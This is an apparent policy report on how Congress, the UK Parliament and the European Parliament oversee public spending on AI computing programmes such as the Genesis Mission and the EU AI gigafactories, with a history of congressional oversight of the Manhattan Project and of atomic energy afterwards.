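| About $467.8 million (November 2026) | The most that three Energy Department offices could spend on the mission | A limit within annual appropriations | A Senate committee's draft, which is not law |

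The $5 billion is the least precise of these figures. The White House announced it without a breakdown by agency or a period for spending it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The pledge is therefore mainly a decision about how to use agency budgets, and gives no reason to expect higher federal research spending. It also includes non-monetary contributions such as NASA's telescope data, which can be valuable to AI researchers, but taxpayers paid to collect much of that data long before the mission existed.

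Some press coverage also misstated what the $5 billion would fund. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) said it would fund 278 projects that officials had chosen from more than 5,000 applications, which would come to about $18 million per project. But those projects came from the Energy Department's $293 million funding call, and would average about $1 million each if the department spent the whole sum on them.

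The $1.2 billion request was for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which the department created in a November 2025 reorganisation to oversee the mission. The money would have helped build several supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Two congressional documents give different sources for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) traces it to unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a briefing paper for a June hearing, describes it as a reallocation from the department's Office of Science, which funds basic research in physics, chemistry, biology and computing.

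The Congressional Research Service's account is more convincing because its figures add up. The administration proposed to transfer $4.7 billion of infrastructure money, with $3.5 billion for power generation and $1.2 billion for the AI office. The science committee's staff understandably saw a reallocation, because the same budget would have cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, almost as much as the AI office would have gained.

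The Senate figure is much smaller and works differently. Wilkinson reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, released in November 2026, recommended a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for mission-related work in three offices. A ceiling limits how much of a department's appropriation officials may use for one purpose. They could spend less, and the ceiling does not add to the department's budget. The figure is in the explanatory statement accompanying the draft bill. Like committee reports, these statements have no legal force, though agencies usually follow them.

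### Why appropriators refused to fund the new office

Appropriators rejected the proposed office but supported the mission. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, compared with the president's request of $7.14 billion. The committee's summary lists the Genesis Mission among the computing efforts that would receive more support from that money. The Office of Science's supercomputing programme would get $1.18 billion, about $71 million more than the president requested.

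In their report on the bill, committee members asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026). They also told the Office of Science to assess its major projects because of rising costs and delays. It would have been odd for them to approve $1.2 billion for supercomputers before receiving this information.

The source of the money probably also counted against the request. The House committee left out both proposed transfers from the infrastructure law and did not count them as part of the president's request. Congress had provided that money in 2021 for other purposes. If the committee had agreed, the administration could have used the money to start a large AI programme while cutting the regular science budget, and future administrations might have treated other unspent balances the same way.

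Members also seem to have preferred offices they already knew. The president requested $10 million for a new Office of Fusion. The House committee refused that as well, but gave the existing fusion research programme $45 million more than he had requested. The Senate committee's reasons are harder to establish, but its draft takes a similar approach, supporting the mission through three offices and limiting the total.

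This approach makes oversight harder. One office with one budget line would have let Congress see in a single place what the Energy Department spent on the mission. With the work spread over several offices, officials have to decide which projects count as part of Genesis, and the total depends on those decisions. The Senate's ceiling would help, because the department would have to add up its Genesis spending to comply.

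### What lawmakers asked

The House science committee has questioned the three officials most responsible for the mission. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, testified at a hearing on Genesis in December 2025, and the committee called Energy Secretary Chris Wright to its June 2026 hearing on the department's budget. Kratsios appeared on 22 July, the day he announced the $5 billion.

At the July hearing, members asked Kratsios about cuts to other research. The House Science Committee's briefing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), shows that the president had requested $4.0 billion for NSF in 2027, $4.8 billion less than Congress provided for 2026. Kratsios acknowledged that total federal research funding would fall. When members raised nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and large gaps between planned and actual allocations in 2026, he said he wasn't aware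 of the details. He also defended a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research proposals to fund. He said fewer proposals now aimed at groundbreaking ideas, and NSF would still make awards on merit.

If NSF contributes to the Genesis Mission from a budget that has fallen by more than half, its support for AI will probably come at the expense of other fields. That could still be a good choice if AI speeds up research as much as the administration hopes. The administration says it aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade. But Congress cannot judge the choice unless officials can explain which research the new commitments would displace.

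Kratsios's position could make such explanations harder to get. He is director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which required Senate confirmation, but the order puts the mission under his other post, assistant to the president. That post did not require confirmation and allows him to give the president confidential advice. Kratsios has testified anyway, but in a dispute the White House could argue that his work on Genesis falls under executive privilege. Congress also has little budgetary leverage over his office, which has a budget of about $8 million for 33 positions, but it has much more over the agencies he coordinates.

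Gil has mainly asked for more money. He told Wilkinson in November 2026 that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He called it a decade-long effort that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own", and described months of sharing details and giving demonstrations to members of both parties. His case is reasonable, because supercomputers need money for years after purchase, and neither company credits nor one-off pledges from other agencies guarantee it.

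So far, he can mostly offer evidence of activity. The large number of submissions shows that scientists want the money, and the department brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year. Congress can't judge from either whether the mission has made research faster or better. Demonstrations also provide limited evidence of this, because the officials who want the funding choose what to show.

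### Oversight of donated computing

In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium, and the total reached $2.5 billion by November. The largest commitments came from Nvidia ($1 billion), AMD ($500 million) and OpenAI ($200 million), according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic and Google also contributed. Because the companies are providing their own products, the total depends on how those products are priced. Credits with a list price of $200 million may cost a company much less to supply, and they are worth little to the public if researchers do not use them.

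The budget process gives Congress little control over companies' contributions. Appropriators have no sum to approve or cut, and USAspending.gov lists what the government awards, not what companies give it. Committees can still request the agreements with each company, and GAO and the department's inspector general can examine how officials chose partners and what they promised in return.

The executive order also sets some standards that auditors can use. The Energy Secretary must set rules on who owns inventions from the mission, how partners may use federal data and models, and how the department vets outside users. Partnerships must protect federal research and "maximize public benefit". But the president imposed these duties on his own department and can change them without asking Congress.

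The donors also have business with the government, which creates possible conflicts of interest. Large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for the $293 million, and the first 278 awards included more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profit organisations. This does not show that anyone received an award because of a contribution. Companies make the best general models and most of the advanced chips, so the programme would probably need them anyway. Still, officials may be choosing among teams that include companies whose help their own programme relies on. Nvidia and AMD also sell chips for supercomputers, which were among the main things the $1.2 billion request would have paid for.

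Federal ethics law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a personal financial interest, but it does much less to address an agency's dependence on a supplier. A laboratory that uses free credits to build its methods around one company's model may have to pay for access once the credits run out, and Congress would then be asked to fund a choice it did not make. NIST has a different problem because it contributes to the mission and also houses the federal centre that tests frontier AI, while several of the mission's donors develop frontier models.

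Congress could check for most of these problems by requiring a fairly simple disclosure. The department would report what each company gave, how the value was calculated, what access to federal data the company received, and which awards went to teams that included it.

### Funding after 11 December

The Genesis Mission is running at fiscal 2026 funding levels, as are the Energy Department and its laboratories, under a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026. At the end of November, another temporary measure looked most likely, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills, only about an extension into February or March.

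On 8 December House appropriators proposed an extension to 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). The measure would also provide full-year funding for Congress itself, military construction and veterans' programmes (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). The Energy Department's full-year budget would be decided later. If the measure passes, the department will not have the $1.2 billion for its AI office, and the Senate's proposed ceiling will not bind it. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the new Democratic majorities would decide how much of the two committees' work to keep.

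The mission also has no authorisation of its own and still rests on the executive order and the department's existing powers. Gil said he had given the relevant committees technical assistance, a term that in Congress often means help with drafting legislation. A law would protect the mission from a future president, who could otherwise end it with another order. In exchange, Congress could require that it also receive the annual report, define what counts as Genesis spending, and set an expiry date.

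## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union check public spending on AI?

The United Kingdom and the European Union rely mainly on auditors, who usually report after the executive has chosen a programme and committed money to it. British MPs question the responsible officials more routinely than members of Congress do, but MPs almost never change a budget. The European Parliament has real power over the EU's budget, but most of the money for the EU's largest AI project is due to come from companies and national governments.

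### How the British system works

The National Audit Office examines whether government departments get value for money. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons who chooses what to investigate and has a legal right to see departments' documents. The law bars the auditors from questioning the merits of a policy. For example, they could ask whether the government paid a sensible price for a supercomputer, but not whether Britain needs one.

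The Public Accounts Committee, a group of 16 MPs, holds hearings on many of these audits. The main witness is normally the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, who as "accounting officer" is personally responsible for how the department uses its money. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan is poor value can demand a written order before carrying it out, and the auditors and the committee then learn of the disagreement.

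After a hearing, the committee makes recommendations. The government must say whether it accepts each one, and it usually gives a date for acting. The Treasury also reports on older recommendations, so the committee's work can still be followed up after a change of government. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) covered committee reports going back to the Parliament elected in 2017.

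By convention, an opposition MP chairs the committee. In March 2025, the chair was a Conservative, although Labour MPs held nine of the 16 seats. In Congress, the majority party chairs the committees, so a president whose party controls both chambers is overseen by allies.

### The inquiry into AI in government

The National Audit Office reported in March 2024 on how well the government had prepared to use AI in public services. A general election followed in July, and the Public Accounts Committee did not question officials until January 2025. The committee published *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that March, so the report's survey figures were at least a year old. Of the 87 public bodies that answered the survey, 37 per cent had deployed AI and 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. The committee found few examples of successful large-scale use and no system for collecting what departments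 had learned from their pilots. GAO found the same weakness in American agencies a year later.

Much of the evidence was about old computer systems, which hold data that AI tools need. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI, estimated that 28 per cent of central government systems were out of date. The government had promised repair plans for the 72 riskiest systems, but 21 of those systems still had no funding. Officials admitted that departments had too often spent repair money on other things. A list of AI projects would not have shown either of these funding problems.

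The committee also found that about half the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Technical architects in the civil service earned 35 per cent less than those in the private sector, a gap of about £30,000 a year. Government bodies are supposed to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use, but by January 2025 the official website held only 33 records.

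The committee made six sets of recommendations, mostly asking for plans, explanations and progress reports. The government agreed with all of them in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), published that June, and set target dates between October 2025 and June 2026. Some of these agreements committed it to little. When the committee asked DSIT to ensure funding for the riskiest old systems, the government described how officials were ranking departments' bids for money but named no sum. Its first step for spreading successful pilots was to "decide scope" and "secure funding". The firmest commitment was on transparency. When DSIT's staff review large digital projects that involve AI, they now check whether the department has followed the publication rules. DSIT also aimed, by the end of 2025, to publish records for all the tools that ministries had identified. That target excluded arm's-length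 bodies, which are public agencies that work at some distance from ministers.

In *Government AI response* (2025), TechMarketView called the commitments encouraging but thought that little had fundamentally changed in the government's approach. The follow-up on skills partly supports that view. The government had promised an answer by March 2026, but the permanent secretary's letter is dated 11 May. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the department planned to raise digital staff from 5 to 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, partly through 2,000 apprenticeships. This target is ambitious, since the department reports that private companies typically have 8 to 12 per cent. The committee can judge later governments against the target, but it cannot make departments hire the staff needed to meet it.

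The committee asked for measures of "progress and spend over time". The government promised measures of progress, value for money and AI adoption, but no figure for what AI costs. British MPs therefore lack a total for AI spending, much as Congress does.

DSIT also set up the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier AI, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. The committee can question DSIT's permanent secretary about their spending too. As in the United States, however, legislators can learn little about the quality of a testing body's tests from its accounts.

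### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Ministers did not need a vote in Parliament to cancel Britain's largest public computing project. The Conservative government had promised £800 million for an exascale machine, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, at the University of Edinburgh. Labour cancelled the project in August 2024, a month after taking office, along with a related £500 million fund. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024).

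MPs approve each department's spending in large totals, so no law had reserved money for Edinburgh's supercomputer, but they could ask questions about it. In November 2024 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated funds to it, as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. MPs were still arguing about this in May 2025, when Kyle's Conservative counterpart, Alan Mak, said the project had been "fully funded" (Villegas, 2025, *Funding for Edinburgh’s supercomputer ‘never existed’, says technology secretary*).

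The two sides may have meant different things by "funded". A government can announce a project and intend to pay for it before the Treasury has put the money in any department's budget. An audit could establish whether the Treasury had done so here, which an exchange between rival politicians was unlikely to do. American law would have protected the Edinburgh machine only if Congress had already appropriated money for it, not if a president had merely promised to fund it.

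The revival also began with ministers. In January 2025 the government published an AI plan that aimed to increase national computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and included a new supercomputer. insideHPC's *UK’s Edinburgh Supercomputer Project May Come Back to Life after ‘Pause’* (2025) reported that the Scottish secretary, Ian Murray, thought Edinburgh "well placed" to build it. In June the chancellor confirmed £750 million for a machine there. Criticism in Parliament and in Scotland probably made the cancellation more politically damaging for Labour. But the AI plan gave the government a separate reason to reverse it, so it is hard to credit MPs with the reversal.

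DSIT's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer* (2025) said the department would work with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, to make sure the machine's size was good value. Construction began in June 2026, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). The project now has a public owner, UKRI, and a stated limit of £750 million, which will both make it easier to audit than the promise that ministers cancelled in 2024.

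### EU auditors and the budget discharge

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is responsible for carrying out the EU budget, and the European Court of Auditors checks its work. Despite its name, the court cannot punish anyone. It has one member from each EU country and about 990 staff. It publishes annual reports on the accounts and special reports on particular programmes.

Parliament uses the annual reports in the discharge procedure, as the European Court of Auditors noted in its account of its work in 2025. Each spring the European Parliament decides whether to approve how the Commission carried out the budget from two years earlier. It can demand information first, and the Commission must act on the comments that accompany the decision. A refusal recovers no money but can do serious political damage. In December 1998 Parliament refused discharge for the 1996 budget, and the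 whole Commission resigned three months later, after independent experts reported on mismanagement.

The delay matters because AI changes so fast. If the EU pays for computing time in 2027, Parliament will not vote on the discharge for that year until the spring of 2029.

*EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors' first audit of the European Commission's support for AI, examined plans from 2018 and 2021. The auditors reviewed the Commission's records, examined ten completed research projects, and surveyed national authorities in all 27 member states, 20 of which replied. The EU had set a target of €20 billion of public and private AI investment over 2018–2020, and €20 billion a year over the following decade. It exceeded the first target, but its investment gap with the United States more than doubled over the same period.

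The auditors mainly criticized the targets, because the Commission had no documented analysis to justify them and had not specified how to measure progress. Its monitoring project produced data only for 2019 to 2021. Only nine of the 20 countries that replied had multi-year targets for public spending on AI, and it was unclear how much each government was supposed to contribute.

The Commission also had a smaller target for its own research spending. It met that target up to 2020 but then fell €600 million short because its next research programme started late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The court recommended labelling AI research spending throughout the EU budget, setting performance targets and checking progress regularly. A common label would also help Congress, because US agencies count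 AI research in different ways.

### The AI gigafactories

Since that audit, the EU has begun a much larger programme of AI gigafactories, which are computing centres big enough to develop and run very large AI models. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Commission invited bids in July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each.

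The legal basis, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), lets the EU cover up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. One or more governments must at least match the EU's share, and a private consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU could contribute up to €510 million. If governments matched that amount, the consortium would pay the remaining sum of a little under €2 billion. The EU and the governments receive computing time in proportion to their combined share, which in this case would be about a third.

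The law let the EU either help buy the equipment and own part of it, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. The tender uses the second method, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Public bodies start paying once the centre works, so they carry less of the risk that it is never finished. The US government gave up that kind of protection when it released Intel from its construction milestones. The drawbacks of the EU's method are that it will own none of the machines and is committing itself now to a kind of computing that its researchers may not want in five years.

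The advertised total for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) divides this into up to €10 billion of EU and national money and €20 billion that officials hope to attract from investors. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firmly committed. With matching national contributions, the public commitment for the first phase is at least €2 billion. A further €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

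The rules address one fault the auditors found by requiring governments to state their contributions before the tender opened, so that bidders could see how much each country would pay. Several governments needed more time to finish their national budget procedures, so the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs the tender, extended the deadline for some sites, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The call now has deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. National parliaments may therefore have more say than the European Parliament over the size of the first phase.

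The European Parliament had only a consultative role in the law. In December 2025 it backed the plan by 604 votes to 37, with 18 abstentions. Its version, summarised in the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), defined a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The Council, where national governments sit, adopted a definition that didn't specify a number of processors, and the tender then allowed smaller sites.

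Executive bodies will do most of the oversight of the finished centres. Each operator must send the partnership's governing board an audit report every January on how people used the EU's share of computing time. The report need not cover capacity the consortium sells to others. A body of the Commission and contributing governments must approve certain deals with customers from outside the EU and any change in a gigafactory's ownership that affects EU interests. If a consortium includes a technology supplier, its contract must contain extra safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Genesis Mission could use a similar rule for its corporate donors.

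Critics doubt that this is enough. Open Future points out that the programme is meant to make Europe less dependent on large global cloud companies, yet the tender lets them be the main early customers, on terms that may exempt their services from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* argues that relying on contracts and investment schemes moves public money and control into private hands. The governments' right to block a change of ownership partly answers that criticism, but it gives them no say over who buys the private share of computing time on ordinary commercial terms.

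### How these systems compare with Congress

| | US Congress | UK Parliament | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| When scrutiny happens | Before spending, in budget hearings and appropriations; afterwards through audits | Mostly afterwards, through audits and hearings | During budget talks, then in the discharge two years later |
| Who can compel answers | Committees, usually with the majority party's support | Committees can summon witnesses, but enforcement is weak | No subpoena power; the treaties oblige the Commission to answer |
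| Whether it can change the sum | Yes, in detail | It can cut or reject a request but not increase it, and almost never does either | Yes for the yearly budget, jointly with governments; it can only accept or reject the long-term one |

British committees get answers from civil servants because refusing would damage an official's career, but outsiders have less to fear. In 2019 the Commons found Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the EU, in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, and admonished him. Within four months he was the prime minister's chief adviser. The European Parliament has even less power over companies. In 2024 it withdrew the entry passes of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined to attend hearings. This is a serious weakness because private consortia are to run the gigafactories. An American committee would be better placed because it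 can subpoena witnesses.

Congress also has much more control than Parliament over how much is spent. Its appropriators refused $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI office. A British government with a secure majority would almost certainly have got the money, because only ministers can propose spending and the Commons last rejected a government spending request in 1919. But British departments get budgets they can plan around, whereas the US Genesis Mission began its fiscal year on temporary funding.

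The European Parliament's best chance to change the gigafactory programme is the long-term budget that starts in 2028. Members are unlikely to reject the whole budget over €4 billion for AI, so they would have to negotiate any conditions beforehand. The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* schedules two relevant reports for 2027, one on whether EU investment in AI and supercomputing is helping European industry and another on whether partnerships such as EuroHPC attract private money. These reports may come too late for the negotiations unless they appear early in the year.

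## What did Congress know about the Manhattan Project, and how did it oversee atomic energy afterwards?

During the Second World War, seven or eight congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project was an attempt to build an atomic bomb. The other members, more than 500, voted to fund it without knowing what the money was for. In 1946, after the war, Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with a legal right to know what the new atomic agency was doing. The committee became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

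### How the army paid for the bomb

According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the government's first spending on it was $6,000 in February 1940. In December 1942 President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on the basis of a report that itemised $500 million of costs, less than a quarter of the eventual bill. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month.

At first the War Department didn't have to ask Congress for money for the Manhattan Project. Wartime military budgets came in large lump sums with few separate lines, so the department used funds it already had. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later explained that his plans changed too fast for a regular budget, so the department gave him money as he needed it. Most of it came from two accounts, one for the army's engineers and another called "Expediting Production". Their stated purposes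 were broad enough to cover building a bomb plant, so they hardly limited the army.

The project needed new money for the fiscal year that began in July 1944. Groves wrote that the department hid its requests for this money inside other requests. He put the project's total spending through the end of 1946 at $2.19 billion.

### Truman's inquiry

Senator Harry Truman came close to discovering the Manhattan Project in 1943. He chaired a special Senate committee that investigated waste and corruption in the defence programme. The committee could issue subpoenas but seldom needed to. In the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*, a man named Tolan recalled that officials came voluntarily because a subpoena would have brought bad publicity.

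In June 1943 Truman's committee began asking about land the government was acquiring near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford works, which would make plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigation. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project.

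Truman dropped his inquiry because he trusted Stimson, who had not told him what the project was. The promise gave Congress someone to hold responsible after the war, but no way to judge in 1943 whether the army was spending the money sensibly. Truman still didn't know about the bomb when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on 25 April, 13 days after Roosevelt died and Truman became president.

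### The leaders who knew

Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush briefed the leaders of the House in 1944. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves's account of the meeting. Stimson went through the costs and the construction schedule. Marshall, the army's chief of staff, explained how the weapon fitted into the war plans, and Bush, who directed much of the country's wartime science, described the science and what the bomb might do. Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin approved "without reservation".

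They also agreed on how to get the money through the House. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the appropriations bill it had put the requests. Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin, and the three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed the requests with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question the requests.

In the Senate, Stimson's group briefed the leaders of both parties and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, bringing the total to seven people. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, however, puts the number at eight and the sum Congress approved in 1944 at $800 million. Because leaders of both parties knew, neither party had much chance of using the spending against the other.

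The New York Times told this story on its front page in January 2024 as if it were little known. The historian Barton Bernstein objected to that presentation in *How Not to Do History by the New York Times* (2024). Groves had already described the arrangement in 1962.

Pry argues that historians underrate Congress, since the project could not have gone ahead without these leaders. The army did need them, but they supplied consent and political protection and did little to test its plans or costs. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had once asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and told members not to ask what it was for. He said the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. Tydings may have embellished the story, but it fits what Groves described.

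### Members' questions in 1945

By early 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Robert Patterson, deputy to Secretary of War Stimson, supervised one of the two accounts that paid for the bomb. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience". He wrote that members resented the project's size and cost and being unable to find out anything about it officially.

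Many more members knew that a huge secret project existed than knew what it was. Patterson and Marshall had mentioned it in general terms to a House subcommittee, in closed sessions and off the record. In February 1945 Patterson asked a second subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into Expediting Production. He said the project was highly secret, had been ordered by the president, and was very important to winning the war. When members asked how much the department had spent, he told them $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

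Representative Albert Engel, a Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. A year earlier he had insisted on visiting the project to check stories of waste, and Patterson had talked him out of it. On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two Republican colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that distinguished scientists and the country's most capable companies backed it. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

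Engel had some leverage because the House was due to debate the funding request four days later, and Patterson badly wanted to avoid any public discussion. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested a compromise in which the department would show Engel roughly how much it had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives to visit the two main sites.

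The compromise was sensible, because Engel could have used such a breakdown to check the rumours about housing without learning that the factories were making material for a bomb. The department could have offered the same figures to a few members much earlier, but it considered doing so only when Engel threatened to make trouble. The Truman committee had less success. When its members decided to visit the Pasco site, the department refused to let them in.

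Officials justified the secrecy by citing the danger that Germany would build a bomb first. They kept the project secret from Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies penetrated it. Stalin already knew about the new weapon when Truman hinted at it to him in July 1945, before most of Congress had learned of it.

Some historians think the secrecy did lasting damage to Congress. *Bomb Power and the Roots of Government Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2010) reviews a book in which Garry Wills argues that the project became a model for later presidents, who came to expect secret money and wide personal authority. Aftergood found the book's thesis "not always clear or consistent". One difficulty for the thesis is that within a year of Hiroshima, Congress had taken a larger part in atomic policy than in almost any other field.

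### The fight over peacetime control

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill drafted by the War Department on behalf of the Truman administration. It would have created a commission with control over all sources of atomic energy and over research into its military, industrial, scientific and medical uses.

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study that includes a history of the joint committee, describes the May-Johnson bill as a plan for military control. Its supporters did not present it that way. Patterson, Stimson's successor as Secretary of War, testified that his department should give up responsibility for atomic energy because the technology had peaceful uses. But the bill gave the commission's administrator broad authority and severely limited the president's power to remove him or the commissioners.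 An administrator with close ties to the army could therefore have run the programme with little interference from elected officials.

Supporters of the bill wanted above all to act quickly. Truman warned Congress that many of the people who ran the plants were preparing to return to their old jobs. Groves later testified that if the government let the laboratories close, it would not be able to rebuild them.

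Some members of the House Military Affairs Committee feared that the bill would let the commission seize property, sign contracts outside the normal rules or even compel scientists to work for it. Others thought that officials might give atomic secrets to other countries. Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether the bill would leave Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", and Groves answered yes. The committee still approved the bill in November, but the White House had begun to worry about the limits on the president's authority, and Truman privately withdrew his support.

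Senators could not agree on which committee should consider the bill. Several objected to sending it to the Military Affairs Committee, because that would suggest atomic energy was only a weapon. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a special committee instead. He had the support of Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican whose own plan for a joint committee had stalled in the House. Vandenberg wanted a small committee, because responsibility would be clearer and the executive would be more willing to trust its members with secrets. The Senate settled on 11 members and made McMahon the chair.

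McMahon's committee spent weeks questioning the scientists and officers who had built the bomb. In December 1945 he introduced a new bill that would put atomic energy under a civilian agency, let the president remove its commissioners, and set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. Truman signed the final version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, creating a five-member Atomic Energy Commission.

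Supporters of civilian control did not necessarily want fewer bombs or less secrecy. McMahon pressed the navy to start planning for atomic war at sea before it had tested the bomb against ships. The committee was unsympathetic when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the project's scientists, argued against building a stockpile. The Act also gave the wartime controls on information a permanent legal basis and made most facts about atomic weapons "Restricted Data".

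The House debate was mostly about patents, private companies and whether the new commission could keep secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members disliked the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" in the bill but feared for national security without them. Hardly anyone in either chamber discussed the joint committee. McMahon had explained in a written statement that Congress needed a means of watching the commission and of changing the commission's powers as circumstances changed.

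### What the Joint Committee could do

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The commission therefore had to volunteer information while decisions were still open, so members did not have to guess what to ask for. Because this duty was in a law the president had signed, officials could not dismiss it as an internal rule of Congress.

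The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to write bills. Normally a House committee and a Senate committee each produce a bill, and a conference committee drawn from both chambers settles the differences. The Joint Committee sent the same text to both chambers. From 1958 to 1977, only four of its annual authorisation bills needed a conference, and its own members made up the conference committees. If the 18 members agreed, they controlled a bill almost from start to finish.

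The committee also had less formal advantages. It had about 20 staff, while the law limited most committees to ten. Members did not have to give up another committee seat to join, so senior politicians were willing to serve and tended to stay for years.

Congress expanded the committee's powers over time. In 1954 it also required the Defense Department to inform the committee about its atomic work, and every agency to supply any information about atomic energy that the committee requested. The original Act had given the commission permanent authorisation, so its officials had not needed the committee's approval each year. The 1954 law required authorisation for new construction, and by 1963 Congress had extended this requirement to everything the commission did.

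From 1951 the commission also had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting on them. The first such rule covered exchanges of secret atomic data with other countries and required a wait of 30 days while Congress was in session. Later rules covered long-term electricity contracts and some payments to contractors. The committee seldom had to use these powers to block anything, because officials knew it could cause trouble and usually reached agreement with it first.

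The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, and then began to press a cautious commission to expand its programmes. In the mid-1950s it fought with the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who was also President Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy. Strauss withheld some information, arguing that he had to be able to give the president confidential advice. This infuriated the committee's members, led by Senator Clinton Anderson. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and his successor, John McCone, won confirmation after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the commission.

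### Strong overseer or industry promoter?

*Government of the atom* (Green and Rosenthal, 1963) is the best-known study of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Its subtitle, "the integration of powers", alludes to the separation of powers between Congress and the executive. In an earlier study, which the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged the committee probably the most powerful in the nation's history. They thought that without it the country would have invested substantially less in atomic energy and had less advanced technology. H. L. Nieburg reported that observers credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with rescuing the first nuclear submarine from hostile navy officers, and with almost all progress on civilian nuclear power.

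There is good evidence that the committee was strong. It obtained information that presidents usually withhold, and when its members were united, Congress nearly always followed them, even against the administration. From 1957 it used authorisation bills to start projects that the executive opposed. No committee had been able to do anything similar during the Manhattan Project.

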